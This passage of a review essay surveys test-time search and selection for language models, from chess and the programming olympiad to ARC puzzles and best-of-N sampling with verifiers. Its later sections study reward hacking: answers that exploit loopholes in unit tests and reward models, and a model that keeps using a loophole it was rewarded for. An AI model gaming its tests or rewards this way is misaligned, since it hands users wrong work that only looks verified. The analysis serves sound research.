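Without an engine, the program's only check on MAV is a parser that rejects replies in the wrong format. A rejected position gets a value of minus infinity, so the search avoids it. Schultz and colleagues say this makes the search robust to hallucinations, but if MAV writes a well-formed position with a knight on the wrong square, the program accepts it, and every later position on that branch inherits the error. A scaffolded search can therefore contain a wrong commitment, although it affects only one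 branch of the tree.

### The same search written as text

For internal search, Schultz and colleagues trained MAV further on search trees written out as text. They built these trees from positions that Stockfish had rated, following up to five moves from each position to a depth of up to three. The text presents each tree in depth-first order and gives the values of the moves at each position, whereas Gandhi and colleagues' traces left such values implicit.

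The model then uses minimax to carry the values back to the starting position. A position where the player is to move takes the highest value among its continuations, and one where the opponent is to move takes the lowest. Suppose MAV first rates move A at 60% and move B at 55%. If the opponent's best reply would leave the player with 40% after A but 52% after B, minimax picks B. In one published example, MAV first preferred a move to d6. After following its top three moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

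The prompt sets the breadth and depth of the tree. MAV then writes the whole tree and its final choice in a single call. On 5,980 positions from existing games, the tree had the requested shape 99.6% of the time. In the first version of the paper, Schultz and colleagues reported that training on the steps of the search, such as expanding and evaluating positions, worked significantly better than training on game moves alone.

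### Playing strength and search budget

Schultz and colleagues measured strength by Elo rating, in which a lead of 100 points normally means an expected score of about 64%. In each game, they set the rating of a basic Monte Carlo tree search, which plays random moves to the end of the game, to 0. Ratings in different columns below aren't comparable.

| Player | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
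|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAV alone, most probable value | 1317 | 1213 | 98 | 713 |
| MAV alone, average value | 1367 | 1278 | – | – |
| External search, 100 simulations | 1435 | 1377 | 342 | 884 |
| External search, 500 simulations | 1592 | 1506 | 445 | 1048 |
| External search, 1,000 simulations | 1633 | 1561 | 499 | – |
| External search, 2,000 simulations | 1707 | 1602 | – | – |

More simulations helped in every game. In chess, going from 100 to 2,000 simulations added 272 points, or about 63 for each doubling. In Connect Four, the 244-point gain from the first 100 simulations is probably a little inflated, because the rating for MAV alone uses the most probable of the 64 value ranges, while the search uses the average over all of them. In chess, switching to the average added 50 points without any search. The gain in Hex is probably a little inflated for the same reason.

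MAV alone reached 2923 on a scale tied to published ratings of chess engines, and the search with 2,000 simulations reached 3209. The search was about level with Stockfish's second-highest setting (3191) and well below the highest (3474). Schultz and colleagues describe this as grandmaster-level play, but they warn that the ratings for the search aren't accurate, because the scale comes from fast games and the search is too slow to play them. With 2,000 simulations, it took about 12 minutes per move on average, while Stockfish had two seconds.

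They tested internal search only in chess, with trees of up to four moves per position and a depth of two. The largest tree covers 21 positions (1 + 4 + 16), far fewer than the smallest external search. The model's rating with internal search also rose as the trees grew, but they give the ratings only as a graph. They also ended these games as soon as one side was ahead by the equivalent of 12 pawns. The search training hadn't included the quickest wins, and the model sometimes moved aimlessly in positions it had already won.

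Both kinds of search improved on the same model's first judgement, but the experiment doesn't show which is better for the same amount of computation. Schultz and colleagues measured external search in simulations and internal search in tokens, and unlike Qin and colleagues, they didn't match the two budgets.

### Unfamiliar boards

Memorized positions can't explain MAV's play in the middle of a chess game. About 10% of all its test positions were also in its training data, but almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 were. These positions were still similar in kind to the ones it was trained on.

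For a stronger test, Schultz and colleagues generated boards by choosing the number and type of pieces at random, subject to a few rules, such as not allowing both kings to be in check at once. Some of these boards can't arise in any legal game. They compared MAV's errors on the random boards with its errors on chess puzzles.

| MAV alone, without search | Chess puzzles | Random boards |
|---|---|---|
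| Chosen move is legal | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Listed moves that are legal | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Legal moves that appear in the list | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Next position is correct | 100.0% | 99.6% |

MAV rarely produces an illegal move or an incorrect position, even on boards very unlike its training data, but a search calls it many times. If one position in 250 is wrong, as on the random boards, a search with 2,000 simulations would contain about eight wrong positions, plus any further positions built on them. At the error rate for puzzles, it would contain at most one wrong position.

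These figures measure how well MAV knows the rules, not whether its estimated chances of winning are accurate on unusual boards, and both searches depend on those estimates. Looking further ahead can correct a bad first estimate, as it did with the capture on g6, because the later positions may be easier to judge. But if MAV misjudges a whole type of position, the estimates further down the tree will be wrong in the same direction, and neither averaging nor minimax will remove the error. The outside program guarantees only that it remembers every branch, computes the averages correctly and plays the most visited move.

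A bad estimate can also keep a good move out of the search. In a chess position with 35 legal moves, a move outside MAV's top five gets a prior of about 0.14%. The external search can still try that move, though it seldom will, while an internal search that follows four moves from each position leaves it out.

MAV trained on 1.2 billion Chess960 positions, which makes Chess960 a weaker test of distribution shift. An earlier chess model by Ruoss and colleagues matched MAV in ordinary chess but fell 70 points behind it in Chess960. Schultz and colleagues suggest that MAV's training on the variant may explain the gap.

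When the search runs outside the model, a scaffold can replace one unreliable part of the model's work and keep the rest. In Hex, for example, MAV had too little training in tracking positions, so a game engine supplied the legal moves, the new positions and the results, while MAV still supplied the values. To do the same for a written search, a program would have to step in while the model is writing, as Kang and colleagues' program did when it blocked illegal moves in Sokoban.

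### Deep lookahead that barely affects the move

MAV learned from its training text how to carry values back up the tree. General reasoning models have no fixed format for this, and they may write out a long line of play without using it. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in four-in-a-row, played on a 4 × 9 grid where a piece can go in any empty cell. They analysed 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are now well behind the strongest models. They used GPT-5 to turn each chain of thought into a tree of moves and replies, and its trees closely matched the ones a person drew for a sample of 140 chains.

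The longest lines the models considered averaged only 1.8 moves, counting each player's move separately. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no significant difference once this breadth was taken into account. With only 14 models, the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect of depth.

Chen and colleagues then asked how much the deeper positions influenced the choice of move. They fitted a formula for the value V of a position s:

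V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (value of the best continuation)

Here h(s) is a quick score based on how central the pieces are and how many lines they threaten to complete. The best continuation is the one with the highest value on the model's turn and the lowest on the opponent's. The formula is ordinary minimax when γ is 1 and leaves out everything after the first move when γ is 0. The fitted γ was close to 0 for every model.

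They also edited the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again. Deleting the final decision and everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate consequences brought all three figures below 5%, and restoring the deeper lines as well lowered them by at most another 2.1 percentage points. This suggests that the deeper lines had little effect on the choice, but the model may have used them earlier to reach a judgment that it then wrote in a paragraph about the first move.

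One explanation Chen and colleagues offer is that ignoring deep positions can be sensible if the model's predictions get less reliable with each move. MAV predicted positions almost perfectly, so there was better reason to rely on its deeper estimates. Monte Carlo tree search uses deeper estimates regardless of the model's reliability, because the program adds every new estimate to the averages at the top of the tree. Chen and colleagues didn't run an outside search with their models, so it's unclear whether one would have improved the models' play. If the models predicted the deeper positions incorrectly, using estimates of them could have led to worse moves.

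## Programming contests and ARC puzzles: scaffolds overtaken by reasoning models

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two successors of o1 in programming contests. One, o1-ioi, used an elaborate hand-built scaffold for outside search. The other, o3, had more reinforcement learning and a much simpler scaffold, and it scored far higher. OpenAI concluded that the strategies o3 had learned made the hand-built ones unnecessary.

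Something similar happened on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. A scaffold built by one independent researcher had the highest score in February 2026, and single models passed it within months. In both cases the newer systems also had better underlying models, so we can't conclude from the scores alone that learned search replaced outside search.

### Ten thousand programs, fifty submissions

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest. In 2024, contestants had ten hours to solve six problems worth 600 points in total. Each problem consists of subtasks with their own points, and only a contestant's best score on each subtask counts. The official grader is a reliable verifier, but a contestant can submit only 50 programs per problem.

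OpenAI made o1-ioi by training o1 further on programming problems and teaching it to write and run C++ programs while reasoning. Each sample the scaffold received was therefore already the product of a learned search.

1. It split each problem into subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs for each.
2. It had the model write programs that generate random test inputs, along with validators, which check that an input obeys the rules of the subtask. It kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, and collected 256 inputs per subtask.
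3. It ran every candidate on these inputs and put candidates with identical outputs in the same cluster.
4. It scored each candidate with a learned scoring function and marked it down for errors on the generated inputs or failures on the public tests. A cluster's score was the average over its members, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it. OpenAI tuned the weights by simulating earlier olympiads.
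5. It submitted the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest down. Once it had solved a subtask, it dropped candidates for any larger subtask that disagreed with the solution on the smaller one's test inputs.

The random inputs came without correct outputs, so they could separate programs that behaved differently but couldn't identify the right one. That choice depended mainly on the scoring function and the public tests.

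In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the scaffold failed to find most of them. Its selection strategy gained 57 points over random choice, while submitting everything would have gained 206.

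OpenAI measured the effects of parts of the scaffold separately on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. The fine-tuned model had a rating of 1807 by itself. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised this to 2092, and the full strategy raised it to 2214. About 70% of the scaffold's gain came from this one simple filter, even though it can accept incorrect programs.

### A slow program to check a fast one

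OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six IOI problems without clustering or a scoring function. It gave the model each whole problem in one prompt, drew 1,024 samples, and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, which would have won gold. An early version of o3 also reached a Codeforces rating of 2724, about 500 points above o1-ioi with its full scaffold.

OpenAI attributed the improvement partly to a checking strategy that o3 learned in training. Contest problems often have an obvious solution that is correct but far too slow for the time limit. When a fast program was hard to verify, o3 often wrote the slow one too and compared their answers. For one problem about strings, o3 wrote test code that ran both programs on random strings of up to four letters and reported any mismatch.

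This check partly replaces o1-ioi's generated tests and improves on them in one respect, because the slow program supplies the correct outputs that the random inputs lacked. The model also sees the result within the same chain of thought, so it can repair a faulty program instead of discarding it. But if the model has misread the problem, both programs may contain the same mistake and agree on a wrong answer. Testing on four-letter strings also won't show that the fast program is still too slow on large inputs.

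The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learned search. o3 still used a scaffold, a program that drew about a thousand chains per problem and chose 50 of them. It was also a better model with more training. OpenAI's comparison doesn't include a run of o3 inside the o1-ioi pipeline, which would have shown whether the pipeline still added anything, or a score for a single chain per problem, which would have shown how much o3 depended on having many.

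### The old pipeline around another reasoning model

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, came closer to testing this. They built a pipeline much like o1-ioi's around gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, and ran it on the 2025 olympiad. The pipeline generated 5,000 programs per subtask and clustered them by their outputs on 100 test inputs.

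Their main change was a tournament between clusters. The program with the longest chain of thought represented each cluster in matches against ten randomly chosen opponents. In each match, the model read both programs and picked the one it judged better, and the clusters were ranked by number of wins. The table compares this with other ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem from the same programs.

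| Selection method | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest chains of thought | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Clusters closest to the majority's outputs | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random program from each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, longest chain from each cluster | 446.75 |

The full method narrowly won a gold medal, as the highest-placed silver medallist scored 436.72 points. It scored 147 points more than random selection, so a scaffold could still substantially raise the score of a model that had learned to search by itself.

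Choosing the longest chains is close to the rule OpenAI used for o3, and here it did worse than choosing at random. The model, prompts and problems were all different, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, but it suggests the rule worked because of something particular to o3. A long chain can mean that the model checked its work carefully or that it was lost. Choosing the longest chain did help among programs that already behaved alike.

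Selection was still the weak point. Going from 50 to 5,000 programs per subtask raised the score from 332.27 to 446.75, or about 17 points per doubling, but the score rose faster without a submission limit. The 5,000-program run used about 7.3 billion tokens to generate the programs and about the same number for the tournament. OpenAI's own entry that year scored 533.29, but Samadi and colleagues note that OpenAI didn't disclose its method or how much computation it used. An outsider can't tell how much of that lead came from the model and how much from a scaffold.

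### Twenty-nine attempts at one puzzle

An ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has two guesses to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, found that each task had been solved by at least two people with no special training. The winning contest entry solved 24% of the tasks, at $0.20 per task.

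Answers to ARC puzzles are hard to verify. A program can confirm that a rule reproduces the examples, but the rule may still be wrong for the new grid, because several rules may fit the examples and the new grid often contains something the examples lack.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a scaffold that samples up to 29 independent attempts from three late-2025 models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight attempts receive the grids as text. Ten receive them as a picture, which Land distorted slightly because exact pictures worked worse. In the other eleven, the model writes a program to carry out the transformation.

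Each format solved some test grids that the others missed. Of the 130 grids that received all 29 attempts in a run on the public tasks, seven were solved only by code, six only from pictures and two only from text. Land also tried to guide the models with hints, reasoning templates and a fixed sequence of stages. All of these did worse on the hardest tasks, apparently because they made the attempts more alike.

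Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the attempts, including their reasoning, in a single prompt of 30,000 to 80,000 tokens, and names its first and second choice. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the two answers with the most points become the guesses. A judge may also combine parts of several attempts into a new answer.

Land had first tried scoring each attempt separately for sound logic, but an attempt can reason flawlessly from the examples to the wrong rule. A judge that reads all the attempts together can find where they disagree. On one puzzle, 12 attempts gave one wrong answer, 8 gave another, and one was right. A judge found that the attempts agreed about the pattern to stamp on the grid but disagreed about stamps that run over the edge. It used its two guesses to cover both possibilities, and one was correct.

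On the public tasks, at least one attempt was correct for 144 of 167 test grids (86%), and the system solved 128. Land calculates that the judges' selections solved seven more than choosing the two most common answers would have, and that a newly constructed answer solved one more. Judging accounted for 13% of the cost. In 17 cases, the judges did not select a correct answer that was available. In one of these, the examples showed water flowing downward, and the new grid added walls. Most attempts did not account for the walls, and the judge dismissed the few that did as outliers.

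These figures come from one run, on tasks Land had used to tune the system. On the hidden tasks of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, the system scored 72.9%, only about three points lower than on the public tasks.

### Overtaken, but by what?

That 72.9% was the highest verified score when ARC Prize announced it in February 2026. The table sets it beside earlier and later results.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
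|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview version | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's scaffold | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's scaffold | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated version | 84.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | – |
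| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | – |

Most of the figures up to Land's system come from Land, and those for Gemini 3 Pro alone come from The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever*. Google announced the 84.6% in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 Sol's result under July 9, 2026, five months after Land's. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls GPT-5.6's cost per task on this benchmark "negligible".

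Scaffolds clearly helped the models of late 2025. Poetiq's scaffold, which refines answers over several rounds, added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score at 38 times the cost. Land describes this as a standalone model's score, but his table credits it to Poetiq. Land's system scored 20 points more than GPT-5.2 at its extra-high setting, at about 20 times the cost, though it also used two other models.

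Then Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 46 points over its predecessor on ARC-AGI-2 for 15 cents more per task. Longer chains of thought may have had little to do with it. DeepLearning.AI's article *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much higher than its predecessor on a general set of tests while using about as many tokens, and credits a better model more than extra computation. Those tests weren't ARC-AGI-2, so the evidence is indirect, but a model that finds the right rule sooner needs less search, both in its chain of thought and from outside.

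It's also unclear which of these results came from a single chain, since a company can run several in parallel and return one combined answer. The Deep Think preview cost 95 times as much per task as Gemini 3 Pro. A single longer chain seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, although we can't tell from the price how the computation was organised. If Deep Think does sample and select internally, its lead over Land's system is partly due to one scaffold outperforming another.

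Land expects the same scaffold to score higher with stronger models, but its lead over the best of them to shrink. On ARC-AGI-2 the lead must eventually shrink, because a scaffold can add at most 7.5 points to a model that scores 92.5%. ARC-AGI-3, a harder benchmark made up of interactive games, leaves more room. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes changing the software around GPT-5.6 Sol so that it kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it. The model then scored higher with fewer output tokens. No verifier chose among candidates, so this is evidence for the value of outside software in general, not for scaffolded search.

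In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings like OpenAI's but rules out software that contains knowledge about the benchmark. In his prompt, Land tells the judges that test grids often introduce new mechanics, which is knowledge of that kind. His scaffold may therefore need changes before it works on other tasks, and he tested it only on ARC puzzles.

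### When another chain is worth drawing

Sampling many chains of thought requires choosing how many to draw and how long each should be. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) compared long chains with short answers from the same model, the now-dated DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They got the short answers by inserting a dummy thought in which the model had finished thinking, so it went straight to the solution.

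With about 3,500 tokens per answer, a long chain was more often right on the first try. When both methods had two or more tries, the short answers had higher coverage. On formal theorem proving, where a proof checker could select a correct answer, parallel short answers did better than long chains while taking a seventh of the waiting time and using a quarter of the tokens. This resembles Qin and colleagues' result on CountDown, but with a general model about two thousand times larger.

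Some of the short answers' advantage comes from how Ma and colleagues equalised the budgets. They cut off any chain that reached its token limit and made the model answer immediately. At 700 tokens on one set of competition problems, the short answers scored 51.3% and the long chains 28.9%, but the limit had probably cut off many of those chains before they made much progress.

Extra chains can also make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose a model gives only two different answers to a problem and the program takes a majority vote among 101 chains. If each chain is right 60% of the time, the vote is right about 98% of the time, but if each chain is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only about 2% of the time.

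Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, measured how often this matters. They ran four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on seven sets of problems and estimated accuracy for every number of chains up to 128. On some problems the models were always right or always wrong, so extra chains changed nothing. On others, accuracy rose towards 100% or fell towards zero as chains were added. The rest showed no clear trend.

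A program usually draws the same number of chains for every problem. Let N\* be the smallest number that gives the best accuracy on the whole set, and N\*(x) the smallest number that gives the best accuracy on problem x. Wang and colleagues define the budget utilization of problem x as

U(x) = N\*(x) / N\*

A utilization of 0.25 means the problem needed only a quarter of the chains it got. Average utilization was below 1 in 79 of 84 combinations of model, problem set and selection method, and in 78 of those it was no higher than about one half. Most problems needed few chains, but a minority kept improving with more, which raised the best number of chains for the whole set. Wang and colleagues call this the overscaling curse.

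All five exceptions used a learned reward model to choose the answer. In those cases, the best number of chains to use for every problem was low, even though some individual problems would have gained from more. With a perfect verifier, adding chains can't reduce accuracy, but utilization was below 0.4 in every case. Much of this waste can be identified only afterward, because the problems the model will never solve aren't known in advance.

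Wang and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate how many chains a model will need from its internal state after it has processed the problem. This cut waiting time and memory use by more than half and changed accuracy by less than 2%.

Land's scaffold uses a simpler rule. It starts with eight attempts and stops if they largely agree. On the public tasks it stopped early for 37 test grids and got 36 right. The puzzle it got wrong had a legend that matched symbols to colours, and the test grid required reading the legend in reverse. Every model applied the legend as it had worked in the examples. The rule checks only for agreement, so it could not distinguish this shared error from an easy puzzle.

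## Best-of-N sampling with unit tests and with reward models

Unlike Land's stopping rule, which relied on agreement among attempts, best-of-N sampling relies on a verifier, so its results depend on which mistakes the verifier fails to detect.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled models up to 10,000 times per problem and showed how much the choice of verifier matters. The models are old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama 3 8B's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a reward model had to choose the answer, accuracy rose over the same range from 40.50% to 41.41% at best. Some of the coverage was probably luck, since only the final answer had to be correct. The coverage of a model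 with 160 million parameters rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000.

Unit tests did much better than reward models as a verifier. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. But Brown and colleagues used the same tests to choose a fix and to grade it, so they couldn't detect a wrong fix that passed.

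### A ceiling that more samples can't raise

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked what happens when the tests have gaps. Suppose each sample is correct with probability p, and a wrong sample passes the tests with probability f. A program keeps drawing samples until one passes. On each draw it accepts a correct answer with probability p, accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f, and otherwise draws again with the same odds. An accepted answer is therefore correct with probability

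p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula. If p = 0.2 and f = 0.05, the result is 0.2 / 0.24, or 83%. Ten samples include at least one passing answer about 94% of the time, and more samples raise that figure towards 100%, but one accepted answer in six is still wrong. On a harder problem with p = 0.01 and the same tests, 17% of accepted answers are correct.

The ceiling reaches 100% only when f is zero, as with a proof checker. In that case, wrongly rejecting some correct answers only increases the number of samples needed. When f is above zero, these rejections also lower the ceiling, because fewer correct answers are accepted alongside the same number of false positives.

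A weak model therefore can't always catch up with a strong one by sampling more. If a strong model is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model in the example can't match it, however many samples we draw from it.

### Weak models and weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems whose unit tests miss many bugs. They used the original tests as the verifier, then judged whether accepted programs were correct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, much larger sets of tests that other researchers had written for these benchmarks. They used at least 200 samples per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, and all date from 2024 or earlier.

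Models that were less accurate on a single sample had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted, and the relationship was nearly linear. For many of the weaker models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the problems less well and write fragile programs that happen to fit the tests. But the formula predicts part of this pattern even if f is the same for every model. With f fixed at 0.05, the ceiling is 83% for a model with p = 0.2 and 99% for one with p = 0.8, because the weaker model writes more wrong programs for each right one. Showing that a weak model's wrong programs are also more likely to pass the tests would require comparing f between models.

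Much of the trouble came from coding problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems analyzed and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. The gap between weak and strong models was wider on these problems.

### Why later attempts are worth less

A wrong program that passes its tests can cause harm, such as a bug in a product. If no program passes, the user at least knows the problem is unsolved. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave one point for returning a correct program, subtracted a penalty for returning a wrong one, and gave zero if no program passed. They looked for the number of attempts with the highest average score, without counting the computation used.

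The best number of attempts was often below 10. With a penalty of four points, it was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan compared. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. The best number varied a good deal between models, though. With low penalties, some of the older models did best with many more attempts, and the researchers found no intuitive explanation for this.

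Later attempts are worse, even though each draw is independent of the last, because the easy problems get solved early and a problem that is still open after a few attempts is probably hard. The appendix of the paper models this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In that model, 58% of problems are easy, and the generator solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept a quarter of all wrong programs. The table shows results for the first three attempts, calculated from these figures on the assumption that the tests rejected every earlier attempt.

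| Attempt | Chance that the problem is hard | Accepts a correct program | Accepts a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 97% | 15.2% | 21.2% |

The third attempt is more likely to produce a false positive than a correct program. If returning a wrong program is as bad as returning a correct one is good, sampling should stop after two attempts. With unlimited attempts, sampling would return a correct program for 72% of problems and a wrong one for the other 28%.

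These results apply to tests written by people, which a programmer often won't have for a new problem. A model can write the tests instead, as in o1-ioi's scaffold, but those tests may also reject correct programs. Stroebl and colleagues left that case to later work.

### Unlucky passes and systematic loopholes

The formula uses a single number, f, for all false positives, but it matters why a wrong answer passed. Some wrong programs pass by chance, because the test inputs happened to miss a bug that most tests would expose. Others pass because the generator keeps making the same mistake and the tests can't detect it.

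One HumanEval problem is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, a small, old model, wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer, so 2.5 would become 2. The program passed because the original tests used only integers.

Suppose 20% of samples are correct (p = 0.2) and a wrong program passes each test with probability 0.05, independently of the other tests. Adding a second test cuts f, the probability that a wrong program passes every test, from 0.05 to 0.0025 and raises the ceiling on accuracy from 83% to 99%. But if 10% of all samples are wrong because they convert numbers to integers, and every test uses integers, those samples will always pass. The ceiling then can't exceed 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, until the programmer adds a test that uses non-integers.

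Comparing the accepted programs also helps identify incorrect ones that passed the tests by chance. These programs tend to have different bugs, so their outputs on new inputs will usually disagree, while correct programs agree. But when many programs exploit the same loophole in the tests, their outputs are identical. A scaffold that groups programs by output, like those built for programming contests, would put them in one cluster, which might be larger than the cluster of correct programs.

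Best-of-N can select answers that exploit this kind of loophole even if the model isn't deliberately gaming its tests. Sampling leaves the model unchanged, so best-of-N can make any type of answer at most N times as likely as in a single sample. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, and a model that searches in its chain of thought can keep using a loophole it was rewarded for, even on problems where nobody runs a verifier.

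### How the highest score selects for error

When a program picks the answer with the highest reward-model score, that score is probably too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be someone who overestimated what the item is worth.

Suppose the quality of an answer and the reward model's error are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is their sum. The highest of 16 scores averages about 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 averages about 4.6. On average, half of each is error. With more samples, the score overstates the winner's quality by more. But the quality still rises, from about 1.25 to 2.3, so random error of this sort makes selection less efficient but not harmful.

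Drawing more samples lowers quality only if the answers with the very highest scores are worse than those scoring just below them. This can happen when a systematic loophole causes the reward model to consistently overrate some rare type of answer, such as a long and confident one that is wrong. A small set of samples seldom includes such an answer, but a large set nearly always does.

One measure of how strongly best-of-N selects is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answers it returns and the model's ordinary answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. To calculate it, replace each score with its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary answers are spread evenly over this range, while the best of N has density N × u^(N−1). Under that density, the average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is

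log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For N = 1,000, it gives 5.91 nats. The formula is exact when no two answers have the same score and is an upper bound otherwise. Each doubling of N adds less than 0.7 nats, so the returned answers move away from the ordinary ones slowly. The formula gives the same number for a good reward model as for a useless one, so it limits how far the answers can move but doesn't show whether they get better or worse.

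### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which stronger selection keeps raising the score and the divergence but lowers the true quality. In best-of-N sampling, this is a number of samples. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its percentile u, except that the answers in the top 1% are worthless. The average quality of the returned answer is then

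N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1)

This value is 0.49 for one sample, 0.81 for ten and 0.36 for 100, and the threshold is at about ten samples. Choosing among 100 samples with a reward model that judges 99% of ordinary answers correctly can therefore give a worse result than taking a single sample.

The theorem behind the threshold has two main conditions. True quality must be bounded, and stronger selection must always shift probability towards higher scores, in a precise sense that best-of-N satisfies. Khalaf and colleagues conclude that average true quality then changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Only the rise followed by a fall is reward hacking, although they title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". By their account, hacking happens when true quality increases with the score among the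 lowest-scoring answers and decreases with it among the highest-scoring ones.

The theorem is also too general as stated, because it doesn't limit how often true quality may rise and fall as the score increases. Suppose the only correct answers are those with scores between the 70th and 75th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer 5% of the time with one sample, 8% with three, 2% with 20 and 63% with 1,000, so its accuracy has two turning points. The conclusion holds if true quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it, which is the usual picture of over-optimization. Without that assumption, a programmer who sees quality fall at 20 samples can't rule out that it will recover with more.

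Finding the threshold requires some answers whose true quality is known. Khalaf and colleagues suggest having a stronger judge, one too expensive to use on every problem, rate these answers. Their algorithm then calculates where average quality stops rising. This only has to be done once, but any errors the judge makes will affect the threshold, and the threshold may not hold for other kinds of prompts.

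A program can also weaken the selection without drawing fewer samples. In soft best-of-N, it picks one of the N answers at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 answers that Pythia-1.4B, a small and old model, gave to a single prompt, after making the scores misleading for the top 5% of answers. From around 50 samples on, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N. They also tested 44-million-parameter reward models trained to imitate a larger one. Choosing the right λ or N also avoided the decline in true quality with these models, but if scores consistently run against true quality, a program can do no better than ignore them.

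### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

A program can lower the scores of the answers that the reward model is most likely to misjudge, instead of weakening selection for all answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this with a method called caution, based on the assumption that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it is usually given.

The reward model processes each answer through a series of layers. Yu, Wu and Block take its internal state at one of these layers and train a second, smaller network to predict that state, using ordinary answers from the generator. The prediction should be good for familiar answers and poor for unusual ones, so the program subtracts the prediction error from the score:

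adjusted score = reward − λ × (prediction error)

They tested this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, using up to 512 samples per problem. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, then also tested it on the harder MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, which covers many kinds of reasoning. The table gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of samples, followed by the accuracy with 512.

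| Answer chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Smallest prediction error | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
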